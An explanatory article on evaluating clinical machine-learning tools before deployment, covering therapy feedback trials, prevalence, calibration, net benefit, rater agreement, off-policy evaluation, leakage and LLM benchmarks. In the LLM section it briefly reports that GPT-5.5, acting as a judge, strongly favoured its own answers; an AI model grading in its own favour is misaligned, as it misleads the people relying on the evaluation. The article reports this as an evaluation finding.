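# Evaluating machine-learning feedback tools in healthcare before deployment

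## What these tools do and how they could help patients

A machine-learning feedback tool analyses health data and gives a summary, score, warning or recommendation to someone who can act on it. The data can be questionnaire answers, clinical notes, recordings of therapy sessions or comments people leave after a hospital stay. The software learns its rules from past examples, such as earlier patients' records, rather than having a programmer write them. Evaluation before deployment means finding out whether the tool helps before a service relies on it.

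Developers have built these tools much faster than anyone has evaluated them. In *Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Settings*, Fihn, Saria and colleagues (2022) described a large literature on developing risk-prediction models but very little on using them in clinics, and they judged the evidence that the models improve care or health to be sparse. Researchers have since published some of the missing trials.

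### Three kinds of tool

A hospital might receive 5,000 written comments a month, more than its managers have time to read. Comment-sorting software labels each comment by topic (waiting, food, staff manner, discharge) and by whether the writer was pleased, then gives every ward manager a monthly count with a few typical comments. No patient's treatment depends on a single label. The writer has usually gone home by then, so any benefit usually goes to later patients, and only if a manager acts on the results, for example after noticing that complaints about late discharge have doubled on one ward.

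Other tools read one patient's sessions, notes or symptom scores and alert the clinician treating that patient. Hisler, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback*, describe one built into SilverCloud, an online programme of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour. They ran a randomised trial of it in the NHS service in Berkshire, England, where a practitioner reviews each client's progress every 10 to 14 days, mostly in written messages of about 150 words. Clients fill in short depression and anxiety questionnaires at each review. Once a client has completed three, a neural network estimates the chance that the client will have improved by the end of treatment. The practitioner sees one of five phrases, from "very unlikely to improve" to "very likely to improve", which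 can change as new scores come in. Practitioners had instructions not to share the prediction with the client, so any benefit had to come from something the practitioner did differently.

Recommenders rank or propose options for a particular patient. PETRUSHKA, for example, ranks antidepressants for people with depression. Doctor and patient use it together in a consultation, which takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026). In the trial, registered with ISRCTN, a public register of clinical studies, the GP collects the patient's history and current medicines, and the patient rates common side effects.

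The ranking is based on adding two estimates, as Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025) explain in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*. From the records of 187,757 patients in English general practice who took fluoxetine, they built a model that predicts how severe a patient's symptoms will be after eight weeks on that drug. From 130 trials with about 40,000 participants, they estimated how much better or worse each of the other drugs would do for a similar patient. Adding the two gives a prediction for every drug. If the model predicts that someone will score 12 points on a depression scale after eight weeks of fluoxetine, and the trials suggest the score would be 1 point lower on another drug, the prediction for that drug is 11. The researchers used much the same method for the chance of stopping the drug and the chance of each side effect. The software then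 combines symptoms, stopping and side effects, each with a weight of one third, into a value between 0 and 1. The doctor and patient see the ranked list and still choose the drug themselves.

### From output to benefit

These tools can help a patient only if the output is correct and arrives while there is still time to act. Someone has to see it and act on it. That action has to change the patient's care, and the new care has to work better than what the patient would have had otherwise.

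Each of these can fail by itself. Timing is easy to overlook. The Berkshire tool needs three completed questionnaires, so a client who fills one in at intake and one at each review gets a first prediction about three or four weeks into the eight-week course whose outcome the network forecasts. The doctor and patient have PETRUSHKA open in front of them, so they are likely to see its output, but a monthly report in a manager's inbox can easily go unread. A therapist may also act on a warning without changing care, for example by sending a worried message and then carrying on with the same programme.

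In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients are heading for a poor outcome. The tool flags 80% of those 200. Clinicians open 60% of the flags and change treatment in half of the cases they open, and the change helps one in five of those patients. The table also gives the result if the developers raise the share flagged to 90%, or if the service instead raises the share opened to 90%.

| Invented example | Starting figures | 90% flagged | 90% opened |
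|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for a poor outcome | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Tool flags | 160 | 180 | 160 |
| Clinicians open the flag | 96 | 108 | 144 |
| Clinicians change treatment | 48 | 54 | 72 |
| Change helps | about 10 | about 11 | about 14 |

The shares multiply, so raising the one with the most room to grow can increase the total most. Even a tool that caught all 200 would help only 12 patients. If the change in treatment worked for two patients in five, the number helped would be about 19 with no improvement to the software.

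In real services, clinicians may mostly open flags about patients they were already worried about, in which case the tool adds less than the table suggests. The example also leaves out false alarms among the other 800 patients. False alarms take time to check, and a clinician who has opened several may stop opening flags. A developer who lowers the threshold for raising a flag to catch more patients can therefore reduce the share of flags that clinicians read.

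### Measuring the effect

In the 1960s Avedis Donabedian, a physician who studied the quality of medical care, distinguished between structure (staff, buildings and equipment), process (what clinicians do) and outcome (what happens to patients). Process measures include whether clinicians open a flag or write an appropriate prescription. Outcome measures include symptoms, treatment failure and death. In the invented example, the opened flags and changed treatments count as process, and the ten people who did better count as outcome.

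Feedback can improve how clinicians deliver care without improving patients' outcomes. In the trial that supplied the data for *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions*, Weck and colleagues gave some trainee therapists scores and brief suggestions on their competence while they treated people with major depression over 20 weekly sessions. The trainees who got feedback became more competent, but their patients' depression fell no further than that of patients whose therapists got none.

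For depression and anxiety, the usual outcome measures are two questionnaires that patients fill in themselves, the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7. The PHQ-9 has nine questions and scores depression from 0 to 27, while the GAD-7 has seven and scores anxiety from 0 to 21. Higher scores mean worse symptoms. Because scores vary from week to week even when the patient's condition hasn't changed, NHS talking-therapy services count an improvement as reliable only when the PHQ-9 falls by at least 6 points or the GAD-7 by at least 4, which is more than measurement error would explain. By this rule, a fall from 16 to 11 on the PHQ-9 is not a reliable improvement, but a fall from 24 to 18 is, even though the patient still has a lot of symptoms.

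Many depressed people get better with time and ordinary treatment, so a falling score is weak evidence that a tool works unless there is a comparison group. Trials therefore compare the tool with usual care, the care patients get without it, and assign the two at random so that the groups should differ, on average, only in the tool. Kendrick, Dowrick and colleagues (2024), in *Depression follow-up monitoring with the PHQ-9*, tested a tool that involved no machine learning. They randomised whole general practices in England and Wales because GPs had said they would find it hard to forget the PHQ-9's questions when seeing patients in the comparison group. Patients in one set of practices filled in the PHQ-9 soon after diagnosis and received written feedback, and their GPs were to repeat it 10 to 35 days later. The main outcome was the score at 12 weeks on a separate depression questionnaire,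 the BDI-II, which runs from 0 to 63.

The monitored patients scored 18.5 on average and the others 16.9, with higher scores being worse. But the monitored patients had also started out worse, since chance does not balance groups perfectly. After adjusting for that and for other differences, Kendrick and colleagues estimated that the monitored patients did 0.46 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.16 points better to 1.26 points worse. A confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data. This one includes zero, so the trial gives no good evidence of a benefit. It also excludes an improvement of 3 points, the smallest that the researchers had counted as clinically important, so this is fairly good evidence against a benefit of that size. At 26 weeks the interval ran from 3.48 points better to 0.21 worse, which includes both zero and a clinically important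 improvement, so it remains unclear whether monitoring helped by then.

Researchers often report an odds ratio for events such as dropping out of therapy, which compares the odds in two groups. The odds of an event are the number of people it happens to divided by the number it doesn't happen to. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 39 studies in which some therapists received regular reports of their patients' scores. Without reports, 24.5% of patients dropped out, so the odds were 24.5 to 75.5, or about 0.32. With reports, 20.9% dropped out, and the odds were about 0.26. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly 1.2, and the pooled estimate, which weighs each study separately, was 1.19. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Here a ratio above 1 favours feedback because the paper divides the odds without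 reports by the odds with them. Some researchers would divide the other way and report 0.84.

### Feedback before machine learning

Lambert and colleagues introduced regular score reports for therapists in 2001, at an American college counselling centre. The argument for them was that therapists are bad at noticing when therapy is failing, and a therapist who does not notice has no reason to change the treatment. Hannan and colleagues, in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), compared clinicians' own predictions with predictions based on a questionnaire and a set of decision rules. According to *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024), the clinicians identified 3 of 550 patients as likely to get worse, and 40 did.

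Besides reporting raw scores, the better systems used earlier patients' data to draw an expected recovery curve for someone with the same starting severity, and warned the therapist when the patient fell well behind it. Researchers call such patients "not on track". The theory predicts that these patients will get nearly all the benefit, since a report that a patient is doing fine gives the therapist no reason to change the treatment.

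Early results were more encouraging than later ones. Researchers express the effect as the difference between the groups divided by the ordinary spread of patients' scores. *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* cites an early pooled estimate of 0.39 from three studies and a later one of 0.10 from twelve. The 2021 meta-analysis by de Jong and colleagues, which covered 58 studies and 21,699 patients, found an effect of 0.15. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems* (Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues, 2022) included only randomised trials and found 0.14. Kendrick and colleagues had taken 0.3 as the smallest effect that would matter clinically. Feedback is inexpensive, so an effect half that size may still be worthwhile, but a trial needs many patients to detect it.

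Results also varied considerably around this average. In the 2021 analysis, about 72% of the variation came from differences between the studies rather than chance. American studies found about twice the effect of those elsewhere (0.23 against 0.11). The effect was 0.19 when researchers measured success with the same questionnaire they fed back to the therapist, and 0.08 when they used an independent one. A patient who goes over the same form with a therapist every week may come to answer it differently without feeling much better, so a sceptic could reasonably think the lower figure is closer to the truth.

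Publication bias can also push the pooled average up, because trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. De Jong and colleagues tested for this in 2021 and found no sign of it. Rognstad and colleagues were less sure. About a fifth of the trials they identified had not reported outcomes in a form that could be pooled. When they wrote to the researchers behind ten registered studies, two sent papers, though some of the other studies may still have been running. Their statistical test also suggested possible bias, but this disappeared when they analysed each of the two most common feedback systems separately, so real differences between systems could explain it.

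Low use also makes the results harder to interpret. In one Dutch trial, only half the therapists actively used the reports, and only their patients benefited, though these therapists may have differed from the others in other ways. In Kendrick and colleagues' trial, 40.9% of the monitored patients had a follow-up score in their GP's records. A small average effect could mean that feedback does little, or that it helps more when clinicians use it but many don't. Most of these trials cannot distinguish between these explanations because few researchers recorded which clinicians read the reports.

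Patients who are not on track seem to gain more, as the theory predicts, but it is unclear how much more. Rognstad and colleagues found an effect of 0.29 for them, while de Jong and colleagues found only 0.17. What the therapist receives along with the warning may matter more. Among these patients, the 2021 analysis found an effect of 0.04 when therapists received raw scores, 0.12 when they received a comparison with the expected curve, and 0.36 when they also received support tools, such as extra questionnaires on motivation or the relationship with the therapist, to help them work out what was going wrong. The last figure comes from only six studies, and Rognstad and colleagues found too few randomised trials with such tools to check it. Still, it fits de Jong and colleagues' 2024 conclusion that a warning without advice on what to do next may achieve little and can demoralise the therapist.

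So far, machine learning has mostly been used to improve the warning. The older curves depended on how ill a patient was at the start and then stayed fixed, whereas the neural network that Hisler and colleagues tested updates its prediction with every new questionnaire. The practitioner still decides what to do about a patient who is "very unlikely to improve".

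## Accuracy tests on stored data

In offline evaluation, developers test a model on the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, before clinicians see its predictions. These tests don't affect anyone's care and cost little, so a team can compare dozens of versions in a week. Most of the accuracy figures that developers publish come from offline evaluation.

A model can fit the quirks of the records it learned from, so developers keep some records back to test it on. A harder test uses patients from another hospital or a later period. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through a harder test of ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894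 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

### Flags and prevalence

ADNEX estimates each woman's probability of having a malignant tumour, and surgeons need a cut-off to use this probability when deciding how extensive the operation should be. At the commonly recommended cut-off of 10%, the model classified 578 women as high-risk, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour, and 316 as low-risk, of whom 20 had one.

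Sensitivity is the share of people with the problem whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the problem whom it doesn't flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Both measures group people by whether they have the problem, which a clinician looking at a flag doesn't know. The clinician wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, here 414 of 578, or 72%.

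The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the problem, depends heavily on how common the problem is among the patients screened (its prevalence). If a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the problem, it correctly flags 80 patients and wrongly flags 90, for a positive predictive value of about 47%. If only 10 of the 1,000 have the problem, it correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags 99, and the value falls to about 7%.

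| Of 1,000 patients | Half have the problem | 5% have it | 2% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the problem | 500 | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 40 | 16 |
| False flags | 50 | 95 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 30% | 14% |

The software is the same in every column. When the problem is rare, there are so many healthy patients that even a 10% error rate among them produces many more false flags than correct ones. Plain accuracy, the share of all patients the tool gets right, does not show this. At 2% prevalence the tool is right for about 90% of patients, while a tool that never flagged anyone would be right for about 98%.

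Researchers often build test data like that in the left-hand column. In a case-control study, they collect some patients who had the problem and a similar number who didn't, which makes a rare problem look common. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. One of the studies used the records of 600 children treated in American emergency departments, 47% of whom had harmed themselves. Its model had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 92%, and 90% of its flags were right. In a group where 2% of children went on to harm themselves, about 18% of flags would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity.

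Spittal and colleagues did this calculation for a hypothetical model that flags people who later have the event ten times as often as people who don't, which is about the best performance in the pooled studies. If the model predicted suicide within a year in the general population, 0.1% of its flags would be correct. The figure would be 17% for suicide among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm in the same group. They concluded that such models are too inaccurate for either screening or deciding who gets treatment.

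Whether 17% is too low surely depends on what happens after a patient is flagged. Five unnecessary phone calls for every useful one may be acceptable, but the same ratio of psychiatric admissions is not. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% depending on the outcome and study design, so a service that helped only flagged patients would also turn away many people who later harmed themselves. Spittal and colleagues would rather assess the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm.

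### Ranking and calibration

Sensitivity and specificity change with the cut-off. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises a model's performance across all cut-offs. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the problem than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91.

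Some researchers call the AUC misleading for rare problems, because a model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false flags. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that the AUC measures ranking equally well at any prevalence, but they accept that no AUC value makes a model useful. The AUC also ignores the size of the probabilities. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% cut-off and the surgeons would treat every tumour as benign.

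The AUC does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% chance of having a problem, about 20 in 100 of them will turn out to have it. The simplest check adds up all the probabilities and compares the total with the number of actual cases. For ADNEX, the probabilities added up to about 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434, or 23% more. A plot of predicted against actual rates showed that the model underestimated the risk over nearly the whole range. A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless, for example if it gives every patient a 5% chance in a service where 5% have the problem.

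Miscalibration is often easy to repair. Van Calster and colleagues refitted the ADNEX probabilities to the new patients with a simple regression, which brought the probabilities much closer to the observed cancer rates without changing the ranking of patients. However, plain accuracy fell at the 10% cut-off, and so did F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The corrected model put more women above the cut-off, so it caught more cancers but raised more false alarms, and accuracy weights false alarms and missed cancers equally. A team choosing by accuracy or F1 would have kept the uncorrected model, even though the corrected one was better.

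### Net benefit

Net benefit puts a price on false alarms. It needs a decision threshold, *t*, which is the lowest chance of the problem at which a clinician would still want to act. Someone who would act at 10% is accepting nine needless interventions for each one that was needed, so a false positive costs one ninth of what a true positive is worth. In general the cost is the odds of the threshold, *t* ÷ (1 − *t*):

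net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

For ADNEX at 10% this gives 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9), or 0.44. This score needs to be compared with those of policies that use no model. Doing nothing for anyone scores 0. Extensive surgery for every woman scores 0.43, close to ADNEX's score even though ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91. Half of these women had a malignant tumour, so operating extensively on everyone was already a reasonable policy. Compared with that policy, ADNEX avoids 33 unnecessary extensive operations and misses about 2 cancers per 100 women. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the missed cancers offset about 20 of the 33, leaving a net gain equivalent to about 13 operations avoided per 100 women.

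The formula is most useful for choosing between tools. In an invented example, a service has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are getting worse. Tool A is the one from the prevalence table, and Tool B is more cautious. Both give only a flag or no flag, so their counts stay fixed while the threshold varies.

| Invented example | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags (of 50) | 40 | 30 |
| False flags (of 950) | 95 | 19 |
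| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.016 | 0.025 |

Tool A finds ten more patients than Tool B but raises 76 more false alarms. It is the better choice for a service that would accept more than about 7.6 false alarms to find one more patient, which corresponds to a threshold just under 12%. Tool A is probably better if a flag leads to a short phone call, but Tool B looks better if a flag takes a senior therapist off other work for an hour. The choice depends on what the service does with a flag and what else its staff could be doing, so no measure of accuracy can settle it.

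When researchers asked clinicians from several countries what threshold they would use for ADNEX, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. Because clinicians' thresholds differ, Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds, alongside the AUC, a calibration plot and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the problem.

Net benefit still relies on assumptions that favor the tool. It counts a correct flag as a benefit even if nobody opens it, and in the example from the previous section clinicians ignored 40% of flags. It also gives the hundredth false alarm the same weight as the first, although a clinician may have stopped reading flags by then.

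### Agreement with human raters

Developers test software that labels text by comparing its labels with those of people who read the same comments. They do this because there is often no later event that would show whether a label was right, such as whether a comment was really about staff manner.

Raw agreement makes the software look more accurate than it is when a topic is rare. Suppose a reader and the software each mark 10 out of 100 comments as about discharge, and 5 of these are the same comments. They agree on 90 comments, the 5 both marked and the 85 neither marked. But two raters who each marked 10 comments at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

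A kappa should also be compared with how well people agree with each other. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, used software to mark LLMs' answers to clinical cases and had three physicians mark 1,296 of the same points. The software's kappa against the physicians' majority vote was 0.86, and the average for each physician against the other two was 0.81. The software therefore agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves.

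The results were less clear on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. The software scored 0.70, and the individual physicians scored between 0.48 and 0.69. Zhao and colleagues sensibly do not conclude that the software did better, since three physicians who disagree that much are an unreliable standard. A service that buys comment-sorting software should ask how well the human readers agreed with each other before judging how well the software agreed with them.

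Unweighted kappa also treats all errors alike. If a tool files a comment saying that staff ignored a patient's chest pain under "waiting", that error counts the same as confusing food with cleanliness.

### Scoring a recommender

Some recommenders list several options that could all be suitable, such as self-help modules for someone with anxiety. Developers often report precision at *k*, the share of the first *k* items that are relevant. If three of the first five modules are relevant, precision at 5 is 0.6. An excellent module in sixth place would not change this figure, and someone has to decide which modules are relevant.

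Accuracy tests on stored data usually count a recommendation as relevant if it matches what the patient or clinician chose at the time, so they measure how well a recommender imitates past choices. A recommender that reproduced every past prescription would get a perfect score without improving anyone's treatment, and one that proposed a better drug than the doctor chose would score lower.

Scoring the recommender on outcomes instead is difficult because the records contain only what happened to each patient on the drug they took. If the recommender proposes sertraline for someone who took fluoxetine, there is no record of how that patient would have done on sertraline.

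One way around this is to use outcomes only from patients who happened to get what the recommender would have proposed, and to give extra weight to those who were unlikely to get it. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and machine-learning researchers call the general task off-policy evaluation. For each matching patient, evaluators divide the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 for no recovery) by the probability that a similar patient would get the same drug. They then add up the results and divide by the total number of patients, including those who didn't match.

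In an invented example, doctors treated 200 patients with drug A or drug B. They preferred A for mild depression and B for severe depression.

| Recovered / treated | Mild (100 patients) | Severe (100 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 56 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| Drug B | 16 of 20 | 32 of 80 |

Overall, 62 of 100 patients recovered on A and 48 of 100 on B. But B had the higher recovery rate among both mild patients (80% against 70%) and severe ones (40% against 30%). Its overall rate was lower only because more of B's patients were severely ill.

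A recommender that proposed B for everyone would have an estimated recovery rate of 60%. Mild patients had a 20% chance of getting B, so each of their 16 recoveries on B counts as 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, which makes 80. Severe patients had an 80% chance, so each of their 32 recoveries on B counts as 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, which makes 40. The total is 120 out of 200 patients. The same calculation gives 50% for a recommender that always proposed A, and the doctors' actual choices produced 55%. The method also works for a recommender that proposes different drugs to different patients.

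The estimate fails if doctors chose drugs for reasons that nobody recorded. Suppose the records left out severity. Each drug went to half of all patients, so every recovery would count double, and the estimates would be 62% for A and 48% for B, the same misleading answer as the simple count. Nobody could detect the mistake from the data. With antidepressants, an unrecorded reason might be that a patient's sister did badly on a drug, or that the doctor thought the patient might take an overdose.

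Estimates also become unstable when doctors rarely chose an option. If only one of the 100 mild patients had received B, that patient's outcome would be counted 100 times, and the overall estimate would move by 50 percentage points depending on whether that patient recovered. If no mild patient had received B, there would be no outcomes to weight. This is a problem because a recommender is most interesting where it departs from what doctors usually do, and the records contain the fewest examples of those choices.

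Randomised data avoid the problem of unrecorded reasons because the researchers set the probability of each option. PETRUSHKA's comparisons between drugs have this advantage because they come from trials.

### Clinical judgment in the data

A stored record contains information that nobody had when the tool would have had to make its prediction. If a model meant to warn on Monday uses a note written on Thursday, its score will be too high. Researchers call this leakage, and it can be subtle. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that developers commonly treat a blood result as available when the nurse took the sample, although the laboratory reported it later.

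Developers can prevent leakage by reconstructing what was on the screen at each moment. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that this check doesn't catch. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, orders a blood test for lactate. The model may legitimately use that order, but the order is in the record only because the doctor was already worried. A model that raises the alarm after the order is placed may look like an early-warning system in the stored data, although in practice it would mostly alert doctors to sepsis they already suspected.

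Staff behaviour can be a very strong signal. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. These models came close to the published results of models that used the full record.

Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version of its sepsis warning tool. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. Kamran and colleagues found that the AUC depended on which predictions they counted. It was 0.62 when they used all predictions from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment.

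An updated version lost much less accuracy. Its AUC went from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when researchers cut off the data at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a blood culture. So the problem isn't inevitable, and a service has to test for it in the particular model it plans to use. Yang and colleagues also warn against reading the size of the drop as the contribution of clinical judgment, because an earlier cutoff changes which patients and hours are in the test.

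Doctors' judgment can affect the label as well as the inputs. The current definition of sepsis in children requires a suspected infection, and Sokol and colleagues note that in practice this means a physician ordered a microbiological test. Doctors order too many of these tests. A model that predicts the label is therefore partly predicting whether a doctor will order one.

In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect depression from three sets of recorded interviews, using either the participant's words alone or the interviewer's words alone. On a set of 116 Italian interviews, one model reached an F1 score of 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participant's, although one would expect the interviewer's questions to be nearly useless for detecting depression.

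This happens because an interviewer's questions depend on the person's earlier answers. In the American interviews, the models that saw only the questions concentrated on a few of them, such as whether the person still went to therapy and whether therapy was useful. An interviewer asks whether therapy is useful only after hearing that the person goes, so the question reveals that the person is in therapy. Burdisso and colleagues had raised the same suspicion about one of the American sets in *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), arguing that published scores from models using both sides of the conversation might be inflated.

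The effect was less consistent on interviews that Watawana and colleagues had held back for a final test. On one American set, the question-only version of the model scored 0.53 and the participant-only version scored 0.68. On the other, the question-only version scored higher, 0.56 to 0.40. These tests had only 47 and 56 interviews, so a few people could change either result. The participant-only version had scored 0.71 and 0.67 on the interviews that the researchers used to choose its settings, so its score on the second set fell sharply, from 0.67 to 0.40, when it was tested on new people.

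A tool that reads therapy sessions could easily do the same. A therapist who senses that a client is getting worse asks more about safety, and a model trained on such sessions may learn to flag those questions. That is acceptable if the tool is meant to help a supervisor find sessions where the therapist was worried. If it is meant to catch clients whose therapists haven't noticed, the developers need to score the model without that cue.

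Yang and colleagues suggest choosing a recorded sign of suspicion in advance, such as the first note that mentions it or the first relevant order, and scoring only predictions made before it. Developers should then repeat the test with a different sign. This method still misses suspicions that clinicians never recorded.

### LLMs and their benchmarks

An LLM that answers clinicians' questions writes paragraphs. Developers cannot score these directly by counting true and false positives, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. Early medical benchmarks came from licensing exams, and LLMs now do so well on such questions that the scores no longer distinguish one model from another.

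Zhao and colleagues tested ten LLMs on 1,536 Chinese-language items written by physicians. On 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines, the models got between 97.5% and 99.7% right, a spread of seven questions. On 852 written cases that spelled out the clinical question, they earned between 29% and 66% of the marks. Each of the remaining 365 items presented a real patient's laboratory report with little context and no stated problem, and on these the models earned between 18% and 45%.

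On the laboratory reports, the models earned an average of 77% of the marks for picking out the relevant findings, 17% for matching them to the right evidence and 16% for the recommendation. An answer with a safety-critical error got no marks, the marks for evidence required a named source, and longer answers tended to score higher. A different marking scheme would have produced different numbers, so the percentages don't measure the share of patients an LLM would advise badly. But a hospital that relied on the guideline questions would have learned almost nothing about how the same models handle a laboratory report.

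Exam questions also differ from what clinicians ask at work. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that American physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, an LLM-based reference tool for clinicians, lightly reworded to protect privacy. OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered the questions. Then 149 physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written which.

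The main measure is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude and Gemini about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, completeness and ease of checking.

The results call for caution. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although Feng and colleagues have no tie to the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and about 1 in 80 finished the survey. Physicians with and without an OpenEvidence account both preferred it on accuracy, but those with an account favoured it more (+34 versus +23). On a separate set of questions from outside the company, its accuracy lead fell to 14 points. Longer answers also tended to win on accuracy, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in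 83% of its comparisons.

The physicians also agreed little with each other. Kappa for physicians judging the same pair was 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five questions and 0.09 on the fifth, ease of checking. Feng and colleagues call most of this agreement moderate to high, which is generous. With over a thousand comparisons the average preference is still clear, but it is only a preference, since nobody checked the answers against patient outcomes.

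Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had just reported the opposite. They found that general-purpose models beat OpenEvidence and a second clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). A panel of three AI models marked the answers to 500 benchmark questions, and 12 physicians marked the answers to 100 real questions from clinicians. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging contaminated benchmarks and an undisclosed conflict of interest, but Oermann and colleagues stand by their study.

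The two studies used different physicians, scoring methods and tool versions, so the reason they disagree is uncertain. Another notable difference is the source of their questions. According to Feng and colleagues, the New York questions came from a hospital's own ChatGPT service. Each study therefore took its real questions from people who already used the kind of tool that performed best in that study. Clinicians may well ask a reference tool and a chatbot different questions, in which case both results could be right for their own users.

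The AI markers are a weaker part of the New York study. Feng and colleagues had the three general-purpose models judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. The models mostly agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but their rankings of the rest differed a good deal. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Even the three models' pooled judgments had a correlation of about zero with the physicians' rankings, although this is a rough measure because there were only four systems to rank.

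A benchmark score can reasonably be read as holding for the conditions of the test. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this idea. Every benchmark makes assumptions about who writes the questions, whether they arrive in one complete message or over a conversation, who makes the final decision and what counts as success. Developers can check some of these assumptions by collecting real conversations and comparing them with the benchmark. Others concern what people do after reading the answer, which no improvement to the benchmark can test.

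They illustrate this with an experiment in which members of the public used LLMs to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario. The models identified the condition 95% of the time when they received a full description written by doctors, and people using the models managed 34%. Raman and colleagues split the gap of 61 points into steps:

| Condition | Correct | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' descriptions, one message | 95% | |
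| Patients' own wording, one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients' own wording, in conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| People making the final decision | 34% | 30 points |

By this estimate, a better benchmark could have revealed about half of the gap in advance. The 30 points at the end are what remains after the other two steps, so that figure includes anything the researchers failed to account for. They also say that the split between wording and conversation depends on which one changes first, and that the numbers may not apply in other settings.

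For clinicians' tools, the assumption that most needs checking may be the one about what counts as success. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which health workers liked notes written with an LLM's help but became no better at ordering tests, including those for malaria, for the patients who needed them. Anyone who measured success by the workers' approval would have judged the tool successful.

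They propose that whoever publishes a benchmark should attach a short form, a BenchmarkCard, stating these assumptions, so that a service can mark which ones hold for its own staff and patients. To limit the work of checking, they say a few samples of real use are enough to test the assumptions about wording and conversation, and services can keep the expensive behavioural studies for the assumptions that matter most. This amount of checking seems right for an LLM that advises on treatment, but it may be more than a hospital needs for a tool that sorts comments about the food. Nobody has yet shown that the forms change which tools services choose.

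## Silent trials on live data

In a silent trial, a service runs the tool on its own live data and hides the output from everyone giving care. Patients get the treatment they would have had anyway, and researchers learn how the tool performs under working conditions.

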